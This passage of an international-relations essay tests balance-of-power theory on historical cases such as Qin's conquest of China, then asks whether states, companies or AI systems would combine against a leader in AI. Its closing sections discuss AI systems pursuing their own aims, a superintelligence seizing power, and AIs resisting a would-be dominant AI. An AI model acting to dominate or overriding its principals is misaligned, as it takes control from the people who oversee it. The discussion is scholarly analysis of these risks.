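The Iraq war is a difficult case for Levy and Thompson's explanation. In 2003 the United States invaded a country, deposed its government and occupied it with more than 100,000 troops, the kind of conduct they associate with land powers. No great powers allied against the United States. Levy and Thompson could reply that Iraq was not a great power. Its fall did not put American troops on the border of Russia or China, and both already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

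China did respond to American power, mostly by arming. In 2020 the US Defense Department reported that China had about 350 warships and the United States 293, although the American ships were larger on average. China also built missiles that could threaten American aircraft carriers far from the Chinese coast, the kind of coastal defence Blagden had in mind. Its 2001 treaty with Russia requires the two to consult in a crisis but not to fight for each other. By early 2026 they had no alliance like the one France and Russia made in the 1890s, though trade with China had greatly helped keep Russia's economy going during its war in Ukraine.

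### The dispute over soft balancing

In 2005 Robert Pape and T. V. Paul separately argued that states were balancing against the United States in a milder form, which they called "soft balancing". These states used diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy, rather than a military alliance, to delay or frustrate the leader. Both scholars' main example was the opposition to the Iraq war. France, Germany and Russia denied the United States UN Security Council approval, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory.

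Brooks and Wohlforth examined the leading examples and found other motives more convincing. Russia sold weapons to China largely because its arms factories needed customers, and it helped Iran build a nuclear reactor partly for the money. European governments developed joint forces to deal with crises like those in the Balkans. Most voters in Germany and Turkey opposed the Iraq war, so their politicians had good domestic reasons to oppose it even if they were not worried about American power.

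Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander made a related criticism in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), arguing that soft balancing was indistinguishable from ordinary disagreement between governments. States had quarrelled with Washington throughout the Cold War too, and nobody had called that balancing.

A government's motives are easier to judge if it sacrifices some of its own interests to weaken the leader in general. France would have been soft balancing if it had made such a sacrifice to oppose the Americans on an issue it cared little about, simply to reduce their influence. Few of the proposed examples show this clearly. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon surveyed such arguments more widely and concluded that at most a weak version of balance-of-power theory might be worth saving. He wanted scholars to study balancing as something that states sometimes do, without assuming that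 the subject belongs to realist theory.

### American pressure on allies since 2025

The test that Crowe's memorandum implies came when the United States began putting heavy pressure on its own friends. In 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on most of them and questioned whether the United States would defend allies that spent too little. In January 2026 he threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries that had resisted his demand for Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory to which several of them had just sent small groups of soldiers. European Union governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American exports, and on 21 January Trump dropped the threat after talks with the head of NATO.

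This was the closest the allies came to combining against the United States. They jointly resisted a threat to territory within days, as Levy and Thompson would expect, but they had not jointly resisted the previous year's tariffs. In July 2025 the EU had accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports and promised to buy more American energy.

Governments elsewhere mainly looked for alternatives. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, just after his government agreed with China to lower some tariffs on each other's goods. The EU concluded trade negotiations with India the same month. India had faced American tariffs of 50 per cent since August 2025, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, had responded with his first visit to China in seven years. In February 2026 he and Trump agreed on a much lower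 rate. None of these governments left an alliance with the United States or joined one against it.

European countries also began to spend much more on defence. In June 2025 NATO members set a target of 5 per cent of output by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for their armed forces. This can hardly be balancing against the United States, since Trump had demanded it and the main danger was Russia. But some details suggest that European countries wanted to depend less on American goodwill. The EU set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons in 2025, and generally requires at least 65 per cent of the value of the weapons it finances to come from Europe or a few close partners.

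Russia is probably the main reason the Europeans went no further. Levy and Thompson list protection from a nearby land power among the motives for allying with a leading sea power, and after 2022 European governments needed American intelligence and air defences for Ukraine. Denmark, which had the most cause for complaint, chose a French and Italian air defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025, but a month later it announced it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters.

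## What historians and the record outside Europe say against the theory

America's allies answered the tariffs and threats of 2025 and 2026 by bargaining, making some concessions and looking for other partners. The American historian Paul Schroeder thought states had behaved in much the same way for centuries, even towards land powers that could invade them. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) he compared three hundred years of European diplomacy with Waltz's neo-realist theory and found that the theory did not fit the history.

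Schroeder's evidence mainly concerns whether states usually balance. Testing the claim that hegemony does not last requires evidence from other parts of the world, because no state has dominated the whole of Europe for long since Rome.

### Hiding, transcending and joining

Besides hiding and bandwagoning, Schroeder described a response he called transcending, in which a state tries to get everyone in a quarrel to accept rules, guarantees or an institution that would remove the danger for good. He thought most states tried one of these responses first, and that many balanced only when they had no other choice.

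In 1785 Emperor Joseph II wanted to trade the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria. Frederick II of Prussia organised a league of German princes against the plan, which looks like ordinary balancing. But some of the smallest German states feared Prussia as well as Austria. They could not stop either by force, so they appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own.

Other states saw a strong neighbour's success as an opportunity. In 1709 Peter the Great of Russia destroyed the main Swedish army at Poltava. Several of Sweden's neighbours joined Russia, though they might have worried about it. Schroeder thinks they mainly wanted a share of the Swedish empire. Prussia and Hanover both gained Swedish land in Germany, and Russia replaced Sweden as the strongest power on the Baltic.

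Schroeder found similar motives in the wars against Louis XIV, where the Dutch had once negotiated with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands, and Austria was often more interested in expanding into Ottoman territory. He also pointed to states that sided with Germany around 1940 and abandoned it when it began to lose. Romania, for example, changed sides in August 1944, when Soviet troops were already in the country.

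His examples cover too many periods to be dismissed as exceptions. But he surveyed cases without counting them, so they can't establish how often states balanced. Many of the states he cites were also too small for their armies to have changed the result. A small German principality hiding from Napoleon is weak evidence about whether states as strong as France would resist him.

### Does hiding count against the theory?

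The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied to Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), which also includes his answer. They accepted much of his history and said his evidence that states mostly do not balance, and that balances generally do not form, was important and inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions.

But they denied that it damaged neo-realism as a whole. In their view, neo-realism assumes only that states live under anarchy, look after themselves, and respond sensibly to dangers and opportunities outside their borders. The small states of 1785 fit this description. They relied on law because they were too weak to rely on armies, so their behaviour still depended on the distribution of power.

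The Elmans added that some realist theories predict domination. Gilpin thought weaker states seldom challenge a hegemon because they expect to lose, so the long periods of French, Russian or British predominance that Schroeder described are consistent with his theory. Waltz, too, expected balancing to fail at times. When there are several great powers, each can leave the balancing to another, and a government may be too divided at home to respond to a foreign danger. The Elmans therefore thought Schroeder was wrong to count the slow responses before both world wars as evidence against Waltz.

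They suggested keeping Waltz's theory until someone produced a better one, while adjusting it or working out where it applies. One adjustment would widen the meaning of "threat" to include a ruler's enemies at home. Suppose a king fears that his brother will overthrow him, and accepts protection from a powerful neighbour. Normally this would count as bandwagoning with the neighbour, but under the wider definition he would be balancing against his brother.

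Schroeder replied that his critics had made the theory impossible to refute by stretching it to cover every sensible thing a state might do. He argued that a state that did not look after itself would hardly be a state, so evidence that states look after themselves could not support one theory over another. He quoted the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a bad theory, "Not even wrong", and said he would return to writing history.

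Some political scientists agreed with him about the problem. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, argued that many realists had reduced realism to assumptions of anarchy and rationality, which their opponents share. This version of realism ruled out only what they called "a few intellectual scarecrows", such as outright irrationality or widespread altruism. They wanted to rebuild realism around conflict and material power. They also doubted that balancing was a good test of it, because other theories predict balancing too.

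The Elmans may be right that a broad realism survives Schroeder's evidence, but it would give a threatened state little reassurance. If the theory is equally consistent with rivals resisting a would-be hegemon, hiding from it or joining it, it no longer implies that anyone will stop the hegemon.

### Coalitions against the strongest land powers

Levy and Thompson complained in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000* (2002) that scholars had hardly ever tested systematically whether states balance against hegemonic threats. Their finished study, published in 2005, went back to 1495. They estimated the leading land power's share of the great powers' military strength and checked whether other great powers had allied against it.

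They found that the other great powers had a strong tendency to form coalitions against a leader with about a third or more of the total, but no general tendency to do so when the leader had less.

A hypothetical example shows how much room this leaves for mistakes. Suppose there are five great powers. The leader has 36 per cent of their total strength and the other four have 16 per cent each. Together the four would outmatch the leader by 64 to 36. They could still win by 48 to 36 if one stayed out, but would lose by 32 to 36 if two did. If the leader first grew to 44 per cent, leaving the others with 14 each, all four would have to join to win, because any three would have only 42.

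This finding is compatible with much of what Schroeder found, because Levy and Thompson studied great powers facing a possible hegemon, while Schroeder also included small states and ordinary quarrels. Neither Austria in 1785 nor Russia after Poltava was close to dominating Europe.

The two approaches conflict more over Napoleon. A count of alliances includes the coalition of 1805 as a case of balancing, though it collapsed within months and Prussia stayed out of it. There are also few independent cases, because most of the years in which one land power was so far ahead fall within a few long struggles.

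The claim that states usually balance therefore seems too broad. European great powers did tend to combine against a land power approaching hegemony, though often late. The evidence does not support extending the claim to small states, to leaders with a smaller advantage, or to leading sea powers.

### Beyond modern Europe

Most balance-of-power theory relies on evidence from Europe, and theorists have often assumed that the theory applies elsewhere. *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests this assumption with eight studies of other systems, two of them on the rise of Rome.

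| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | About 900–600 BC | Assyria conquered most of the region; the Babylonians and Medes took its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion in 480–479 BC |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC and after | Rome defeated its rivals one at a time and came to rule the whole region |
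| Northern India | About 600–232 BC | The kingdom of Magadha absorbed its rivals and, under the Maurya dynasty, ruled most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered every other state |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and the Incas each dominated their region until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was usually the leading power, and Korea and Vietnam accepted a lower rank |

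The results of such a test depend on its definitions. Kaufman and colleagues said that a state has hegemony over another when it effectively controls the other's foreign policy. They classed a system as a hierarchy if one state dominated most of it militarily and politically, even if some members remained independent. They called a system balanced if it had two or more leading powers and none dominated.

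They also defined balancing strictly. An alliance counted only if its purpose was to check a possible hegemon of the whole system. Joining the strongest power to defeat a local enemy counted as bandwagoning. They looked for internal balancing too, including attempts to copy a stronger state's army or administration, because rivals might have tried hard to resist and still lost.

They wrote that in their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony". In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, a journal article on the same project's findings, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) concluded that lasting hegemonies formed routinely and that balancing did little to explain why some systems avoided them.

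They blamed failed balancing partly on buck-passing, in which each state leaves others to resist the threat, and partly on governments disagreeing about which state was the real danger. Copying a rival's reforms can also be difficult, because nobles or officials who would lose from the reforms have reason to block them.

Rome benefited from the confusion over which state was dangerous. In 201 BC Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was expanding in the Aegean. Rome was stronger than Macedon, but it was farther away. It defeated Philip in 197 BC and, after another war, abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC. It then punished Rhodes, which had tried to mediate in that second war, by taking away most of its mainland territory and ruining much of its trade. Pergamum and Rhodes had balanced against the nearer threat and helped a more powerful state to dominate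 them.

Greece's resistance to Persia is the best case for the theory, but only about thirty Greek cities fought together against the invasion. Argos stayed neutral, and Thebes joined the Persians. Distance and the sea also made it hard for Persia to keep a large army in Greece. However, the editors found no consistent effect of geography across their cases. Mountains may have helped keep the Greeks divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting in Iran.

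### How often did one state prevail?

Kaufman and colleagues also classified international systems by the number of leading powers in each decade, using a much larger data set that covers most of known international history. They reported that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common. This contradicts the view that balance is the normal condition, but it does not support the view that one state nearly always wins.

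Counting the decades a system spends under a hegemon can mislead about how often bids for hegemony succeed, because a success may last much longer than a failure. If coalitions in one system defeat four would-be hegemons over two hundred years, and a fifth then succeeds and rules for two hundred years, one state has dominated for half of the decades even though only one bid in five succeeded.

The scholar Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni challenged the conclusions of Wohlforth and his co-authors in the same journal in 2009. Any such dispute must partly concern where a system ends. Rome ruled nearly everyone around the Mediterranean, but it never conquered the Parthian empire to the east or most of the German tribes to the north. If these peoples belonged to Rome's system, Rome was less dominant than it looked from Greece. The editors would still class that system as mainly a hierarchy, because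 their criterion does not require control of every member.

Defenders of the theory could also point out that rivals did sometimes combine eventually. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian empire together, but only after Assyria had dominated much of the Middle East for over a century and civil war had weakened it.

### How Qin defeated the balance in China

Ancient China is the strongest counterexample because its states understood alliances well and had used them against earlier bids for hegemony. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) compares China before 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both had independent states, frequent wars and shifting coalitions.

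For about three centuries, rivalry among China's states looked much like Europe's. Qi led an alliance against the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin defeated Chu in 632 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, then overextended itself and fell to its neighbour Yue. In the fourth century BC, Qi twice stopped Wei from subduing its neighbours. Qin, on the western edge of the system, mostly fought defensively. It even acted as a balancer in 505 BC, when it saved Chu from Wu.

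Qin began a thorough reform in 356 BC, when it was weaker than several of its rivals. Its officials gained their positions by merit and administered the country down to individual households. It gave land to registered men, taxed them heavily and conscripted them. Soldiers could win land and honours, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death. Other states had tried many of these measures, but Qin applied them more completely.

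By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC. It won 47 of those 51. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that beat it did too little damage to stop its rise.

The other six leading states spent much of this time fighting one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often seized land from states already busy with another enemy. It was also hard to tell which state was the greatest danger. Qi was at least as strong as Qin until about 288 BC, and Qin joined an alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin's partners had helped remove the most obvious threat, but also one of the few states that could have stopped Qin.

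Qin used promises and bribes to keep its opponents apart. In 312 BC, it was weaker than the alliance of Qi and Chu, so it offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about half a kilometre) to break with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The king of Chu attacked in anger, but without Qi's help he lost and could not collect the rest.

Even a well-led coalition could fail this way. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

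Qin also made it hard for its enemies to recover. It first took land near its own borders, which gave it bases for the next war, and killed defeated soldiers in large numbers. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered them one after another, using bribes to discourage any last alliance.

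### Why Europe did not go the same way

Hui asks what Europe's would-be hegemons lacked. Her main answer is that the early ones raised armies in ways that weakened them. The Habsburgs and the French kings hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices. They got soldiers and money quickly, but gave up control of future taxes and of their own administration. She calls the result a "balance of relative weaknesses", because each side was too exhausted to defeat the other completely.

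Revolutionary France introduced conscription and direct rule, and Napoleon came much closer to matching Qin's success. But he still depended on allied troops, who could desert him. About half of the 600,000 men he took into Russia came from his allies, whereas Qin raised about 600,000 from its own population for its final war against Chu. Britain's ability to borrow cheaply also gave Napoleon's opponents a source of money that Qin's rivals never had.

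Hui's comparison explains more than the observation that Europe balanced and China did not, but she fits it to two known outcomes. She acknowledges that nobody could have predicted the result of such a contest with certainty, and no one has a measure of how much reform or deception is enough. Qin's conquests are not in doubt, but later writers compiled some of the stories about its tricks and may have exaggerated how clever its envoys were.

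Qin's conquest refutes the claim that coalitions always stop a would-be hegemon, but it can't show that most bids would succeed. The six states had several chances to stop Qin. Hui thinks the outcome may have stayed open even after Qin became stronger than all six combined, until the king of Wei dismissed his general in 247 BC. A less suspicious king might have kept him.

### Strong and weak versions, and how long hegemony lasts

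In a review of recent books on the subject, Nexon separated three kinds of theory that scholars often confuse. In balance-of-power theory, anarchy itself tends to produce balances. A theory of power balances explains why a particular system has no dominant state, with possible reasons such as geography or the leader's internal collapse. A theory of balancing explains when governments arm or ally against a rival, whether or not they succeed.

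Nexon concluded that the combined arguments and evidence of the four books he reviewed refute the strong versions of balance-of-power theory, in which balances are the normal result. A weak version might still be defensible, in which anarchy gives states reasons to resist a stronger one but other pressures can be greater. In a passage quoted in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he explains that the weak version keeps Waltz's account of why states might balance but drops his prediction about the result. Scholars who expect hegemony can accept this version too, since they also think states care about relative power.

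The weak version of the theory gives almost no support to the claim that hegemony does not last, because it does not predict outcomes. History gives some support to a less reassuring claim, that no hegemony has lasted forever. But empires have often ended through rebellion, succession disputes or outside invasion, after the rivals that might have balanced against them had disappeared.

Qin fell in 206 BC, only fifteen years after unification. The First Emperor had fought on new frontiers and had demanded so much tax and forced labour that his subjects had little to lose by rebelling, and revolts began soon after he died. Several of the conquered states reappeared during the fighting, but the Han dynasty soon reunited the country, building on Qin's administration, and ruled it for most of the next four centuries.

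## Would states and companies combine against a leader in AI?

An alliance of Qin's rivals could still defeat it in 247 BC, ten years after Qin came to hold about half the territory in their system. Some researchers think a leader in AI could go from a modest lead to dominance in months, which would leave its rivals much less time to notice, agree and act.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Such an actor would be a global hegemon. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "not at all clear" that AI could ever give anyone this advantage, because the leader would have to make nuclear retaliation almost harmless to itself. Others worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile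 missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

### When the leader passes half

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, looks at how a country could become dominant without weapons in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to make more AI workers, which make more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is time and k is a constant.

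In this model, the other countries can prevent dominance by trading among themselves, as long as they start with more than half of world output. Suppose world output starts at 100. If the leader has 60 and the others trade with one another as a bloc with 40, the bloc reaches only 100 by the time the leader reaches 600. If the leader has 25 and the bloc 75, the bloc reaches 750 while the leader reaches about 36. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but Forethought thinks it might reach 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

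Rivals whose combined capability exceeds the leader's can also lose that advantage if they wait too long to combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has 30 units of AI capability and three rivals have 25, 25 and 20. If the leader's capability doubles every six months and each rival's doubles every twelve, the leader will pass the rivals' combined total in about 15 months.

| Months | Leader | Rivals together | Leader's share |
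|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 6 | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 12 | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| 18 | 240 | 198 | 55% |

For the first seven months, any two rivals together outweigh the leader. After the ninth month it takes all three, so the leader needs to buy off only one of them. A little before the fifteenth month, the leader passes half the total and even all three rivals together are too weak. If the rivals take six months to agree that there is a danger, six to negotiate and six to pool their computers, they finish after 18 months, about three months too late.

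Copying would help the rivals a great deal. If it let them double every eight months, the leader would not pass half for 29 months. Forethought considers copying the best objection to its argument, since rivals can learn from published results, train their models on the answers the leader's model gives, and take apart any machine they can buy. It concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large and deliberate effort to keep its technology at home.

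The example assumes that allies can add their capabilities together, as they can with soldiers. But three laboratories with mediocre models can't combine them into one good model, although they could pool their computers to train a new one. Half is also an arbitrary threshold for conquest. A leader facing nuclear-armed states might need far more, which would give its rivals more time.

### How long a lead has lasted

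The best public evidence on how long AI leads last comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines language models' scores on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

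Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a leader can get ahead of everyone else. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap of 8 index points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As of 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a longer lag for cyber capabilities, of six to seven months.

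So far, nobody has kept a large lead for long. But GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and o1 all came from American companies, so the rapid turnover is weak evidence about how long one country can stay ahead. The index also can't include a system that a company keeps entirely to itself. A lag of the same length matters more if progress speeds up. A follower four months behind has about 63 per cent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every six months, but only 6 per cent if it doubles every month.

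### Do the others outweigh the leader?

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in large clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent, which leaves roughly 10 per cent for everyone else. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Brookings thinks no coalition of middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea could match American spending.

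These figures are strong evidence against the premise that the others are stronger together. But several competing companies own the American computers, and computing power does not translate directly into the power to conquer. Other countries also control things the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan produces a large share of those chips.

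Specialists are split on whether the concentration will last. Brandt and Segal surveyed more than 300 people between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Forty-six per cent expected that by 2035 only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54 per cent expected dozens. Few answers fell near the middle. Most respondents lived in North America, so the survey mainly reflects opinion in the leading country.

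### Deterrence by sabotage

A state too weak to outweigh a leader in AI may still be able to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

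Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no state could rely on a rival's promise not to misuse superintelligence, so each has a strong motive to act first. They say states would also have the means, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. Their proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

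This plan avoids the hardest part of the balancing argument, since one capable state can act alone without having to trust anyone. It also needs only to delay the leader. In the invented case, setting the leader back six months at the end of the first year would return the shares to 30 and 70 and give the rivals the whole year again.

David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Political scientists at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that carries on risks little more than the programme it would lose by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply with the more modest claim that the threat would still make the leader spend money on protection and steer it towards less risky methods.

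The threat could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if developers learn to protect their projects against spies and hackers, rivals could stop them only with missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States, both nuclear powers, going to war over activity that looks harmless, although the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

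Rivals may not recognize the threat from a leader in AI in time to combine against it. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count planes and missiles, but AI is hard to count and the tests of its abilities are imprecise. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that rivals will notice, because spying on rival projects is already part of intelligence agencies' work. They are probably right about China and the United States, but doubt seems justified elsewhere. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that other advanced economies do not grasp how far and how fast AI is moving.

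A leader could try to make its rivals less tempted to attack it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show, before it gains any decisive advantage, that it would not use one to destroy other states. Public promises would be weak evidence of this, because a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill loses little by breaking them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy other states. But because rivals are uncertain, a little reassurance might be enough. If a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then attack, the overall chance of an attack is 10 per cent. Halving the last figure would reduce the overall chance to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify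 a war.

### A leader that sells access

Access to the leading AI is a good bribe because it costs the leader little, few others can offer anything as good, and the leader can withdraw it, as Germany could stop buying Bulgarian tobacco. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, describes a strategy in which a great power gives middle powers exclusive access in return for their resources and factories, shutting its rival out of their markets. The White House openly aims for "global dominance through technology exports" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026).

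A leader that behaves this way resembles a sea power more than a land power. It earns money from other countries' trade and does not need their territory. Its industry also has the high fixed costs that made naval strength so concentrated. The incentives that drew great powers into alliances with the leading sea power would also lead states to buy AI from the AI leader.

Whether a leader in AI resembles a sea power depends on how it uses its systems. An AI that runs another country's offices could also help attack its networks, and a decisive strategic advantage would threaten other governments as directly as a land power like Napoleon's France did. Rulers had months or years to watch an army grow and march, but a leader in AI might switch from selling access to making demands without moving any troops. Other states could therefore treat it like a sea power, and not combine against it, until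 it was too late to resist.

Middle powers get conflicting advice on how to prepare. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that they compete on putting AI to use in their economies and governments. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small partnerships among countries that each control a necessary part of the supply chain. Such a partnership could bargain as a group, but it would not be a balancing coalition in the usual sense because it would contain no great power.

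A plan in Forethought's newsletter goes further. Middle powers would help the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to its best AI, and would threaten to supply chips to China if they didn't get it. Later they would ask for the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the bargain, and finally they would insist that any American superintelligence refuse to attack them. The plan's author admits that this last step would require the United States to permanently give up some of its military power to an AI, which many Americans might think insane. Middle powers also lose leverage the longer they wait, as the rivals do in the invented case.

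### A company in the lead

A leading company, unlike a leading state, has an authority above it. Its competitors can sue or complain to regulators, and its government can restrict it or take it over. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about using its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. This looks to Segal like an attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. Yet Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

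Rival companies have less reason to combine than rival states do. A company that falls behind can sell itself, and its staff can find other jobs. Competition law may also treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Competitors have kept any one company from dominating mostly by each trying to overtake the leader, which is the closest thing companies have to internal balancing. Epoch's 17 changes of lead are evidence of these efforts.

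If one company pulled far ahead, its own government would be the most likely to oppose it. Segal doubts whether officials would understand the danger, because the laboratories know the technology better than the regulators do. He thinks a laboratory with superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power.

### What states and companies had done by October 2026

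No great powers had allied against the United States over AI by October 2026. China was arming on its own, and had spent the previous decade speeding the transfer of AI to its armed forces. The closest thing to a coalition was the United States and some of its allies, which restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Forethought considers extending these controls the most likely way for one bloc to outgrow the rest.

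Many other governments started national AI programmes, which fit internal balancing best. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the case for these "sovereign AI" strategies, and Liu lists South Korea, Britain and the European Union among those pursuing them. She thinks complete self-reliance is impossible. The programmes offset the leader's advantage only partly. Britain's Sovereign AI unit, for example, has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which began inside Google's parent company. According to another Chatham House study, the search for independence, together with higher defence spending, could still leave the industry with more centres of power.

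The United Arab Emirates bandwagoned with the United States. According to Chatham House, it gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre project. It bargained hard with its money and energy resources and won large concessions. Like Italy and Hungary in the 1930s, it bandwagoned for profit, though it joined a seller of technology rather than an army at war.

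In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the Americans also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. This is closer to what Schroeder called transcending, in which states try to remove a danger by agreeing on rules. It is neither balancing nor bandwagoning, since the two strongest powers were talking about dangers to both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence until it was safe, and would suppress other projects if necessary.

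Some of the companies called for restraint that month too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies accept outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and seek international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were leaders themselves, so nobody in this exchange was combining against a leader. A common slowdown would hold them back, but also make it harder for others to catch up.

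## Would AI systems combine against the strongest among them?

So far, people have decided whether and how to resist a leader in AI. Some writers expect AI systems to help resist one day, because a system trying to dominate the world would threaten other AI systems as well as governments. AI systems might combine against the strongest one, much as players of many board games gang up on whoever is about to win.

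The question arises only for systems that pursue their own aims or decide for themselves how to serve their principals (the people, companies or states they act for). If every system did exactly what its principal wanted, the principals would choose the alliances.

### The argument from many AI systems

The hopeful argument has five premises, and its supporters often leave the last one unstated.

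1. There will be many capable AI systems, and the strongest will be weaker than the rest combined.
2. Their aims will differ.
3. Each would do worse if another came to dominate.
4. They will notice a bid for dominance in time to stop it.
5. Whatever they protect by stopping it will include people.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), an essay on gaps in the argument that AI could destroy humanity, Katja Grace describes a scenario in which many AI systems "strive for various things" and none takes over. She attributes this to the systems having no property, votes or wages, and to widespread distrust of them, rather than to rivalry among them. She also compares AI to corporations, which are powerful and have different aims from everyone else, but are mostly kept under control by people and other organised groups. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to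 Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that her points either have replies in existing work or disappear if one states the case for danger slightly differently.

Grace's essay also gives a reason to doubt that each system would do worse under another's rule. A chess player who cares only about the game on the board should not spend time accumulating resources. An AI system with similarly short-term aims would have no reason to seize power and little reason to stop another system from seizing it. Systems with long-term goals are more likely both to resist a leader and to want to become one.

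The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue more directly for having many systems in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

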